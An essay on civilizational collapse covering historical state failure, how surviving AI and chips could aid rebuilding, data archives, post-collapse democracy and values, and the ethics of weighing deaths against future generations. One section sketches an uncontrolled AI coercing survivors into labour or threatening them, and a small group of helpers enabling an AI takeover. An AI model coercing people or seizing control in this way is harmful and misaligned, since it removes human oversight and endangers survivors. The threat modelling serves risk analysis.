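Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has collected the lifespans of 300 states over 5,000 years. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp found states become more likely to fall during their first 200 years and remain at high risk afterwards. Kemp calls these states "Goliaths" because they are large, rely on violence and are more fragile than they look.

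The subjects of such states often had little to lose when their rulers fell. A farmer no longer had to pay taxes or serve in the army, and he could keep growing his own food. NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), a notice for one of Kemp's lectures, summarizes his view that collapses "have usually been a good thing for most people" but that this will change. He expects a modern collapse to be long and worse than any before, according to Penguin Random House's page for his book, *Goliath's Curse*.

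One reason is that modern systems are fast and closely connected, a weakness that also worries Dartnell. Most people in a large city have no land or farming skills, and they would lose food, water and medicine along with their government. States also have nuclear weapons, which they might use as they collapsed. Roman likewise worries more about the fragility of modern society than about the size of any particular shock.

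Ancient collapses were also regional. When the western Roman Empire fell, its eastern half survived, and China and Persia still had their own states and craftsmen. People in the West could later trade with and learn from them. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no such neighbours.

Kemp's argument is stronger on the scale of death and suffering than on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild. Modern city dwellers are less able to survive without the state than Roman farmers were, but survivors would inherit printed science, better crop varieties, large stocks of refined metal and the knowledge that germs cause disease. Much would depend on whether at least one large region kept its factories and universities running, because it could then help other regions recover, as the rest of Japan helped Hiroshima.

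## How AI would help or hinder rebuilding

The survivors Rodriguez describes inherit books, scrap metal and whatever they remember. If their society relied on advanced AI before it collapsed, they might also inherit machines with expertise in almost everything. Or they might find that very few people had ever learned to do the work AI had done.

### What surviving machines could do

A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought AI and robots would make large setbacks less likely than his 10% example assumes. Robots don't catch diseases, and they need mines and power stations instead of farms. A few AI systems could also hold practical expertise in nearly every trade.

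AI would help most after a pandemic, which would leave data centres and power lines intact. A nuclear war would destroy many of them, and a long grid failure would shut down most of the rest. Survivors would therefore have the least access to AI after the disasters that damaged their harvests most.

AI cannot yet maintain itself without people. Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organization METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could go on making copies of itself after every human had died, using its own robots, mines, power plants and chip factories. In January 2026 she wrote that current systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree mainly about robots. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years.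 He argues that robot hands are still clumsy and that a robot is of little use if it has to go back to the factory every week. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by the AI that controls them.

Helping to rebuild requires much less of AI than being self-sufficient does, because survivors can do the physical work. Lee expects that an AI model could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do every job. With that guidance, someone who had never seen the inside of a power station could help repair one.

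Survivors of a catastrophe could use the AI they had, but keeping the AI industry running would be much harder. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, including miners and power workers. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about 8 million people, and with most of them busy growing food, they could not support that industry.

### Power, chips and spare parts

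Without operators, most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels can last about 30 years, but many home systems shut down when the grid does, so survivors would have to rewire them with car batteries and salvaged electronics. A server with eight data-centre chips can run some large open-weight models and draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. The windmill generator Rodriguez describes averages just under 6 kilowatts, so it could run this server a little more than half the time. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

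The chips would wear out sooner than the panels if AI Impacts, a research group, is right that they last five to seven years. Others think they could last for decades if people kept them cool and clean. If chips failed at random after an average of *L* years, the share still working after *t* years would be

*e*^(−*t*/*L*).

For a data centre with 100,000 chips in constant use, this gives:

| Average life of a chip | Working after 30 years | Working after 100 years |
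|---|---|---|
| 6 years | About 670 | None |
| 20 years | About 22,000 | About 670 |

If the chips all wore out at about the same age, the supply would run out sooner. Survivors could make it last longer by running a few chips and storing the rest, though stored electronics also decay. But if rebuilding industry took a century or much longer, as Rodriguez expects after the loss of both industry and farming, surviving chips would help the first generation or two much more than the people who completed the recovery.

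To keep using AI for longer, survivors would have to make new chips. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies can do each step of chip production, that the steps take place in different parts of the world, and that engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship.

A simpler chip industry might be enough. Machines that draw chip patterns with a beam of electrons are much easier to build than today's most advanced chip-making machines, but they are extremely slow, so one participant in an online debate about whether AI could outlive humanity suggested filling enormous warehouses with them. This would make no commercial sense today, but survivors with no other source of chips might do it anyway. The AI would also have to run on fairly few chips. If it needed thousands to control each robot, it might use up the salvaged supply before it could make more.

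### How long models and knowledge would last

MacAskill expects almost all digital archives to decay eventually if nobody maintains them and power grids stay down for years. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page, the industry standard requires a fully worn server drive to keep its data for only three months without power. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* gives the requirement for consumer drives as one year at 30°C.

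These are minimums for drives that have used up their rated life, and many do better. In a small test described in Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD data retention test shows promising results after six years*, USB sticks had no corrupted data. TechSpot reports that the storage company Iron Mountain finds about 20% of archived hard drives from the 1990s unreadable, so most still work after roughly 30 years. Drives in a damp, abandoned building would probably do worse.

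Whether a model survives depends more on the number of copies than on how long any one drive lasts. If each drive independently had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of losing all five copies on five drives would be about 1 in 3,000. Many people have downloaded the popular open-weight models, whereas the best closed models are in a limited number of company data centres, which an enemy might attack. If AI were widely held, survivors would be more likely to have a useful model, but so would people who wanted to misuse one.

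Survivors would also need a computer that could run the model. MacAskill notes that old hardware needs matching drivers, operating systems and other software, and that some systems won't work until they contact a licensing server. He thinks later people would have very little chance of simply switching an old aligned AI back on. A commenter was more hopeful about people who started at once, because for the first couple of decades they could ask the AI how to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to longer-lasting storage and keep a few machines running.

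MacAskill is also pessimistic about whether knowledge of alignment would outlast a collapse. Much of it is practical, such as which training methods worked and how to interpret strange behaviour, and only a few researchers have it. A collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people would probably kill most of these researchers and leave the others struggling to survive.

Several readers disagreed. One thought the most important ideas behind AI would fit in a small book, although people who found it later would have to do a lot of work to apply them. Another expected a later society to search hard for old knowledge, partly out of curiosity and partly because investors could make fortunes by learning which technologies had succeeded. A third suggested that anyone who rediscovered how to build powerful AI would probably also rediscover how to align it, because techniques such as reinforcement learning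 are used for both.

The third reply works only if alignment is fairly easy. The search for old knowledge could also make the second attempt more dangerous, since investors would be looking for whatever made AI powerful and profitable. The reader who predicted the search acknowledged that AI might then advance even faster than it does today. But governments would know from the start that such AI was possible and might prepare for it earlier. Much depends on which knowledge returns first, because people who had recovered how to build advanced AI but not how to control it could be worse off than people who had lost both.

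### Skills that people no longer practise

Rodriguez doubts that survivors would lose many essential skills unless about 99.99% of people died, but that estimate assumes that people still do the work. If AI had replaced 99 of every 100 people in a trade, a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave as few people with that skill as one that killed 99.99% would leave today.

Chip-making shows how much a society can depend on a few workers. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost details that thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the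 rest by trial and error.

If Cotra is right, chip-making would depend on the AI surviving instead of on those workers. The AI might survive a pandemic and be able to teach people the work. But after a grid failure, the only good instructions for restarting the power stations might be on computers without power. Power companies could reduce this danger by keeping printed manuals and having their staff practise restarts without AI.

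### Weapons and software left running

Some of the machines that survived a war would be dangerous. No past collapse involved large numbers of autonomous weapons. Most of these weapons would probably stop working fairly soon, because drones need power and repairs, unlike landmines, which can kill for decades without maintenance. A solar-powered base that recharged its own drones could remain dangerous for longer, and armies would have the strongest reasons to put such bases around the ports and power stations that survivors would most need.

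Hostile software could outlast the drones. It could remain on stored drives and spread again when people reconnected them, with no software company left to issue fixes. Survivors might have to run parts of the grid by hand until they had clean equipment. Someone could also have tampered with a model's weights before or during the war. A printed checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would let survivors confirm that their copy matched the original, if they could trust whoever printed it.

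An AI system that nobody controlled would still need people. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own supply chain would probably doom itself. But a collapse leaves survivors, and an AI with a few working data centres could offer them medical or farming advice in return for labour, or threaten them. With today's technology, it might run for some years on existing equipment, but it could not replace its chips. The danger would grow as automation reduced the number of workers it needed. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra says that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could make a takeover possible.

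### Whether a setback would buy time

Some people who expect advanced AI to be fatal see one benefit in a collapse. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a proposal on an AI forum, suggests that a collapse might delay the development of AI by decades or centuries while basic theoretical work on alignment continued. One commenter went further and said a nuclear war or severe pandemic might be one of the few remaining ways to survive advanced AI. They reasoned that alignment research needs much less capital than building AI, and that a smaller population would have fewer competing AI projects.

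Another reader asked why people shouldn't then worry that the commenter would try to cause such a disaster. The objection is serious because anyone who accepted the argument would have a reason to kill a large part of humanity.

The supposed benefit to alignment research is also doubtful. A society that could barely feed itself could support few researchers, and without computers they would have to do mathematics on paper. Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on large models, and that work would stop when people stopped building the models.

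A smaller setback might hardly delay AI. Developers can keep copies of their models in many places and resume work in any surviving data centre with enough chips. If a war destroyed the main chip factories but spared most data centres, the AI race could restart as soon as the power returned, perhaps while governments were still rationing food. Whoever held the most surviving chips would have a lead, and rivals could not catch up by buying more. Control of AI could then shift from many groups to one, while the courts and legislatures that might restrain the winner would be weakened.

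A deeper collapse would probably cause a longer delay, but it would also destroy more of the knowledge and institutions people would need to use that time well.

### Archives and refuges

When a reader asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them somewhere safe, MacAskill replied that this might be very cost-effective. Several larger archives already exist or are technically possible.

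GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* stores 21 terabytes of software on 186 reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. Each reel includes a guide that people can read without a computer. GitHub later added Wikipedia and a "Tech Tree" of readable works about computers and the technologies behind them, as it describes in *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. The software dates from February 2020 and leaves out most large files, so the vault contains no recent advanced AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about nine reels at the same density.

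Glass could store data for longer. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes a laser that writes data inside the kind of glass used for oven doors. Accelerated ageing tests suggest that the data would last at least 10,000 years. The research ended in 2025, and according to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica* (2026), the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

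| Medium | Estimated life | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| CD | About 50 years in good conditions | A working disc drive and computer |
| Paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Knowledge of the language |
| Archival film | About 1,000 years | Magnification for text, a scanner and computer for coded data |
| Glass | At least 10,000 years | A specialized camera and decoding software |

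All the estimates of long lifespans are extrapolations, since nobody has stored modern film or laser-written glass for centuries. The most durable medium also requires the most technology to read. Paper would be the best choice for instructions on farming, medicine and electricity, and for explaining how to read the other archives. Copies should be kept in many places, because survivors without ships could not reach an archive in Svalbard.

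Written records would still leave out much of what experts know. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* therefore also proposes refuges where researchers could live and work after a disaster. Each would have food stores, people with practical skills, and enough farmland or fishing to give some residents time for research. It would be far from large cities but close enough to transport that researchers could get there before the crisis. It would need strict rules about who could join, because too many people could exhaust its food.

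A commenter warned that a refuge for a chosen few would remind the public of the arks that villains build in disaster films. The proposal is a self-described "shallow dive" and reports no trial. Crews in submarines and at Antarctic stations live in isolation for months, but they rely on supplies from outside, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a small community could feed itself for decades and still do research. A refuge would probably have a better chance if it also stored spare chips and an open-weight model, and used them to help its neighbours repair pumps and treat infections. The neighbours would then have a reason to protect it.

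## Whether the world after a catastrophe could correct its course

The archives and refuges that could speed up rebuilding would help a dictator as much as a democracy. Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill both expect a catastrophe to leave people with worse values and institutions than they have today. OscarD thinks they are too confident and that a rebuilt world would quite likely be democratic.

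### The case that a fresh start would be worse

Beckstead set out his argument in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). Over the last few centuries, people have abolished slavery, spread democracy and religious tolerance, moved towards equality for women, and brought violence to its lowest rate in history. Beckstead knows of no other period with comparable progress, and nobody is sure what caused it. He compares humanity to a sapling whose caretaker doesn't understand how saplings grow, and so could not be confident that it would reach its full height after losing 40% of its branches.

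Past disasters provide little reassurance. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed at most about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. A commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that the plague helped surviving peasants in western Europe, because labour was scarce, wages rose and serfdom almost disappeared. Beckstead replied that medieval Europe is a poor guide to what such a loss would do now. It is an even poorer guide to a nuclear war, since the plague left survivors with more farmland each, while a nuclear winter would ruin harvests.

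Beckstead thinks civilization would probably recover fully. But disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people are so much more likely than extinction that even a small chance of lasting damage from them matters, as in MacAskill's argument about setbacks.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and that the world is more democratic today than it would be in most replays of history. He also expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. He presents both claims as personal judgements and gives little evidence for them.

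The world is less democratic than it was a few years ago. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and puts democracy for the average person back at its 1978 level. *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that 74% of people live under autocracies. Another 19% have fair elections but weak checks on their governments, which leaves about 7% in full liberal democracies. Still, Our World in Data finds that the world is much more democratic than it was half a century ago, and that people reversed the declines of the 1930s and of the 1960s and 1970s. MacAskill's premise therefore holds for most of history, though there is less democracy for a catastrophe to destroy now than there was at the recent peak.

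### Who would survive, and how they might govern

OscarD first disputes that a nuclear war would destroy democracies in particular. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa would also suffer badly. The places OscarD expects to do best, such as Australia and New Zealand, are unusually democratic. OscarD chose these places partly by asking language models, though a study of sunlight-blocking disasters also ranks Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient.

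This reply works well for nuclear winter, but not for every catastrophe. An engineered pandemic might spare whichever countries closed their borders fastest, including dictatorships. Australia and New Zealand also have only a little over 30 million people together. If a billion people survived worldwide, about 97% would live elsewhere, many under governments that were already autocratic. But the two countries' influence would far exceed their share of the world's population if they kept their factories and universities while others lost theirs.

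MacAskill's claim about replays of history is harder to test. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it, then checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, but concludes that if a few dozen independent societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features.

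The arithmetic roughly supports this. If each society has a 4 in 74 chance of becoming partly democratic, the chance that at least one of 36 does so is about 86%. But on average, only about two of the 36 would.

OscarD argues that the societies that industrialize first will matter most, and that the one that eventually dominates is likely to be democratic because inclusive political institutions support long-run growth. OscarD cites *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. This argument may be weaker after a collapse. The Soviet Union industrialized quickly under a dictatorship, largely by adopting technology that others had invented, and survivors would also copy existing technology for a long time. AI could weaken the argument further. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their governments no longer need human workers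 and soldiers.

Remembering democracy would help people restore it. OscarD expects people in places like Australia to remember it and want it back if rebuilding takes decades or a few centuries, but perhaps not if it takes thousands of years. Rodriguez's best guess is that rebuilding after a deep collapse would take about 100 to 3,700 years, so the memory might not last long enough.

OscarD also tentatively mentions an argument that favours MacAskill. People in a world that had never had democracy would be unlikely to ask how often democracy arises, so the fact that people are asking is slight evidence that our history was unusually favourable.

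OscarD expects the survivors' values to be about as good as those of people today. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting. Over several years, though, communities that cooperated would probably do better than armed loners, because they could farm, share tools and defend their stores. Survivors would also inherit moral beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong. OscarD thinks values would likely decline towards the historical average, but not all the way.

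People who cooperate within their community may still mistreat outsiders. A village that shares its grain fairly, for example, might drive refugees away or enslave them. OscarD's argument therefore answers MacAskill's worry about cooperation better than his worry about impartiality. Their views are also closer than they first appear, since OscarD agrees that the world after a collapse would probably be somewhat less democratic than today's.

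### Bad values that last just long enough

Denkenberger worries that even if good values would eventually return, a totalitarian state or advanced AI could make worse ones permanent first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power might become locked in during the coming century, even without an existential catastrophe.

The danger depends on whether values recover before advanced AI does. Suppose that bad values last *m* years on average and are equally likely to end in any year. The chance that they still prevail when people rebuild advanced AI after *t* years is

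*e*^(−*t*/*m*).

If *m* is 50 years, the chance that bad values still prevail when AI returns is 82% after 10 years, 37% after 50 years and 2% after 200 years. A moderate war that left most data centres standing could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than one that destroyed them, because AI would return while people were still frightened and angry. A deeper collapse might also damage values for longer. If *m* rose to 500 years, the chance after 200 years would be 67%. Denkenberger is right that eventual recovery is not enough, though nobody has measured how long such damage lasts.

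### How disorder can end in one ruler

Wars often end with a victor. The winner of an AI war might seize the surviving chips and weapons while its rivals were too weak to resist. People who tolerate disorder to avoid tyranny usually assume instead that disorder leaves power divided.

Suppose a general war had a one-in-five chance of leaving a single world government, and otherwise left the number of countries unchanged. Caplan guesses that the risk of a thousand-year tyranny is 25% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so the overall risk after the war would be about 5%. That is 50 times the risk in a world that keeps all its countries.

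War can also concentrate power inside a country. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, studied 135 conflicts since 1948 and compared the countries involved with countries that had stayed at peace. Ten years after a conflict began, the countries at war scored 13% lower on an index of democracy, even though the median conflict had lasted only three years. Their governments censored the press more, purged more judges and restricted freedom of association. Their chance of suspending the constitution, usually about 5%, was 16 percentage points higher in the first year. Part of the 13% gap is probably progress that the countries at war missed, because the average country became more democratic over a decade.

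Benmelech and Monteiro found a decline in democracy in civil wars and in conflicts that the government won, but none after wars between states or after defeats. Governments that became less democratic during a conflict were no more likely to win it, which suggests that leaders were using the war as an opportunity to weaken democracy. Researchers also found no link between violations of democratic standards during the Covid-19 pandemic and reported deaths.

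The result for wars between states is somewhat reassuring about a war between AI powers, but no war since 1948 has been as large as the world wars, and 78% of the conflicts in the sample are civil wars. A collapse would probably cause many internal conflicts as governments, militias and towns fought over food, and these would resemble the cases in which democracy declined. The drop in democracy was steepest, at about 30%, when none of the countries involved had fought before. Countries with earlier wars showed no clear decline, perhaps because they had fewer checks on their leaders left to lose.

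In *Peace through Security*, Toft finds that civil wars are much more likely to restart after a negotiated settlement than after a military victory, and that rebel victories may help countries become democratic. This fits Benmelech and Monteiro's finding that democracy did not decline after defeats, since a rebel victory is a defeat for the government. Democracy seems to be in greater danger when a government wins and then keeps its wartime powers.

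A government can gain extraordinary powers without fighting anyone. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. Part of this difference may exist because leaders declare emergencies in countries that are already in trouble. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five formerly stable democracies and found that leaders also used talk of urgent threats and extraordinary powers that the law did not call emergency powers. Removing emergency clauses from a constitution would not be enough to prevent abuse.

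Leaders can use a disaster as an excuse to expand their power. On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid-19. The same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about the disease, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*. A disaster that killed billions would give leaders a far better excuse, and AI could let them enforce their decrees with fewer willing officials.

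MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of 19 years for every law and constitution. Governments have made this work for at least one international project, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding countries began with interim agreements, reopened talks after five years and had permanent agreements in force four years later. Expiry dates would protect less well against a leader who controls the parliament that votes on renewal, or the AI systems that carry out the law.

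### Europe after Rome

The best-known historical argument that collapse can lead to something better is about the Roman Empire. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth was possible because the empire fell and nothing like it returned to Europe. Rome had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20%.

Europe's political division made it harder to suppress new ideas. In *Excerpts from Escape from Rome*, Scheidel explains that its rulers and churchmen were at first no more tolerant than those elsewhere, but could not coordinate across borders. After the Reformation, the Catholic Church had even less power to silence dissent. A thinker in trouble with one authority could find protection under another, and a shared European culture let ideas spread between states.

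Even if Scheidel is right, the benefits of Rome's fall took some forty generations to arrive. Roman power broke up between the fifth and seventh centuries, and north-western Europe pulled far ahead of the rest of the world only in the eighteenth and nineteenth.

Europe was also an exception. In most other regions that had large empires, new ones arose after the old ones fell. In *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, Turchin (2020) notes that China's periods of division became shorter over time. Both historians attribute much of the difference to the great Eurasian grassland. Mounted nomads threatened the farming societies near it, which united into large states partly in response, while western Europe was far enough away to remain divided. Missiles and cyberattacks can reach any region, so survivors might be under more pressure to unite than medieval Europeans were.

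China's history supports Scheidel's view that division encourages invention. Turchin cites research that Chinese gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when the country was divided and hardly at all when it was united. He thinks competition between states also forces rulers, elites and ordinary people to compromise, because neighbours can conquer a state that cannot cooperate internally. This happened to Poland-Lithuania in the eighteenth century. But states armed with nuclear or biological weapons might destroy one another before the better-governed ones could prevail.

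Turchin, who has worked with Scheidel on other projects, also doubts some of the method. Scheidel makes claims about what would have happened if history had gone differently, and Turchin thinks such claims need explicit mathematical models. Rome is therefore good evidence that something better can eventually follow collapse, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

### The institutions of 1945 and the bomb

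Recovery was much faster after the Second World War. Within a few years, governments had founded the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies. France and West Germany, whose people had fought three wars in seventy years, put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority in 1952.

Much of this depended on who had won. Korea was under Japanese rule until 1945, when American troops occupied the south and Soviet troops the north. The south became a democracy in the late 1980s, and the north is still a dictatorship. Beckstead notes that the war might have ended worse, with serious consequences for social progress. The United States also ended the war with its factories intact and could help its allies and former enemies rebuild, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no country able to do this.

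The First World War is a less hopeful case. Governments founded the League of Nations to prevent another such war, but a larger one began twenty years later. Rust thinks the first war arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the second war. If disasters tend to cluster like this, survivors may face the next one before they have time to learn from the last.

Governments in the 1940s also failed to agree on how to control the atomic bomb. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* recounts how the physicist Niels Bohr, who had helped the Allies develop the bomb, tried and failed to prevent a nuclear arms race between Washington and Moscow. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. Under his plan, the United States would give up its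 bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and refused to surrender its veto in the UN Security Council. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both governments had seen what a single bomb did to Hiroshima, but they could not agree which of them should take the greater risk while the controls were being set up. Countries that tried to put advanced AI under joint control after a war would have the same problem, especially if one of them had a large lead.

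After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. A treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. These measures probably made the world safer, but the arms race that Bohr and Baruch had hoped to prevent had already begun, and the measures did not end it.

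### Whether disasters teach

A catastrophe might still do some good as a warning. Beckstead accepts that people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for better preparation against pandemics. But he sees little sign that it made anyone more careful about nuclear weapons, and he expects the lessons of most disasters to be similarly narrow.

A catastrophe may not even lead the world to prepare well for another of the same kind. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) judges that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. He thinks it is in some ways worse off, because pandemics have become a more partisan subject and fewer people trust vaccines.

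Scientists learned more than governments did from both pandemics. After 1918, researchers took until 1933 to isolate a human influenza virus, and the World Health Organization began monitoring the disease worldwide in 1952. In 2020, scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. But a faster vaccine helps less if more people refuse it. Survivors of an AI war could similarly get better at building secure software while remaining just as hostile to their rivals.

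Soeren Mindermann, commenting on Beckstead's essay, objected that the 1918 influenza is the wrong comparison because it was not caused by a failure of cooperation, and that a disaster that was might make governments more willing to cooperate in general. Beckstead replied that many wars have had this cause, yet they have done little to help governments cooperate on climate change. The record after 1945 partly supports both of them. Governments built institutions for many kinds of cooperation, but they failed to cooperate on the atomic bomb, where the stakes were highest.

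Mindermann also suggested that a setback could give institutions a few more centuries to improve before people developed dangerous technology again. Beckstead doubts this because a catastrophe could slow social progress as much as technological progress. He also thinks much of the preparation for a new technology is easier shortly before it arrives, when people know more about what it will be like.

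One test of whether people had learned from a disaster is whether the same danger would now end differently. After a pandemic, laboratories would have to spot a new germ sooner, essential workers would need to have protective equipment, and most people would have to be willing to accept a vaccine. After an AI war, rivals would have to be able to inspect one another's data centres, and leaders would need more time to check a warning before they retaliated. These changes would also have to outlast the people who remember the disaster. If rebuilding advanced AI took a century or more, nobody making the decisions would have lived through the war.

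A world government that prevented all further wars could meet this standard and still be a permanent tyranny. Frightened survivors might well accept such a government, as Thiel fears. A lesson would count as course correction only if people also kept the power to revise it, through elections, expiry dates or some countries' freedom to try something else.

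## Weighing the deaths against the chances kept open

Even if survivors of a war eventually built a better society than today's, the people who died would gain nothing from it. In the largest nuclear war that researchers have modelled in detail, about 360 million people die directly and more than five billion are left without food. A permanent tyranny might kill far fewer people but deprive every later generation of its freedom. To compare the two, people have to decide how much the future matters compared with the lives of those now alive.

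### Parfit's two wars

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. But those 80 million people could have descendants. Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old.

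Parfit thought people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries.

These two groups might disagree about tyranny, which Parfit's comparison leaves out. A regime that kept its subjects content but permanently ended free inquiry would destroy most of what the second group values, while a utilitarian might think it far better than extinction. Parfit's argument also depends on recovery. If the 80 million survivors and their descendants stayed poor forever, the second group would see much less difference between the two wars.

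### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. People who gave the expected ranking then said which step was greater, the one from no catastrophe to 80% dying or the one from 80% to everyone dying. The table gives the share who chose the second step.

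| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and reach a very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% in the happy-future version. Among people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on, it was already 86% in the basic version, though this group had only 28 respondents.

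Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them. The zebra and sterility versions support the first point, although the effect of sterility was not statistically clear in the American sample. The happy-future version drew attention to the future, but it also guaranteed that humanity would recover and that life would be better "in every conceivable way". In a separate American survey by the same team, people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Someone who doubts that survivors would recover or live well could side with the majority in the basic version without ignoring future generations.

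Newer surveys suggest that most people want to prevent extinction but don't consider it the top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. In one survey, Americans ranked preventing it sixth among eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the risk this century at 5% but said it would have to reach 30% to deserve top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. A short course on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value did not change people's priorities. These answers suggest that few people would readily trade present lives for distant possibilities, though they don't settle whether such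 a trade would be right.

### Why the deaths might come first

Some philosophers hold the person-affecting view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Nobody is worse off for never having existed, so this view gives no weight to the people who would have lived after an extinction. Parfit (2017) calls such principles "deeply mistaken" and points out that they imply it would not be wrong for everyone to choose to have no children and so end human history.

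A strict person-affecting view also removes much of the objection to permanent tyranny. McMahan (1986) shows why in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, which applies another of Parfit's arguments to the debate about whether nuclear war or Soviet domination of the world would be worse. Domination would change whom people met and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the regime. If their lives were worth living, the regime would not have made them worse off. The view therefore counts mainly the effects on people alive today, and for most of them a war that killed billions would probably be much worse than a tyranny.

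McMahan rejects the view because of what it implies about a simpler case, a policy that slightly benefits people today but permanently lowers the quality of life in the further future. Because the policy also changes who is born, it makes nobody worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong. McMahan concludes that people have a moral reason to ensure that future generations exist and live well. He doesn't say how many present deaths this reason could justify.

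Another objection is that living people have a right not to be killed, whereas McMahan accepts that failing to bring someone into existence violates nobody's rights. On this view, a government may not start a war that kills billions just so that later generations can choose their own institutions. The objection is strongest against deliberate attacks, such as bombing a rival's data centres when a nuclear reply is likely. It is weaker against a government that leaves the risk of war higher by refusing to join a world state, because that government has not killed anyone and a tyrannical world state would also violate the rights of living people.

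Many people would risk death to defend their country's freedom, but McMahan disputes that this justifies risking a nuclear war to avoid tyranny. He argues that a person may be willing to risk death only because others will live on if they die. He also notes that people who would rather die than submit could still choose death under domination, while a nuclear war would kill many who would have preferred to live.

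### How much future there is to lose

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully, but doubts that their numbers are as large as others assume. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk *k* of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then

(1 − *k*) / *k*.

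At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect 4 more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

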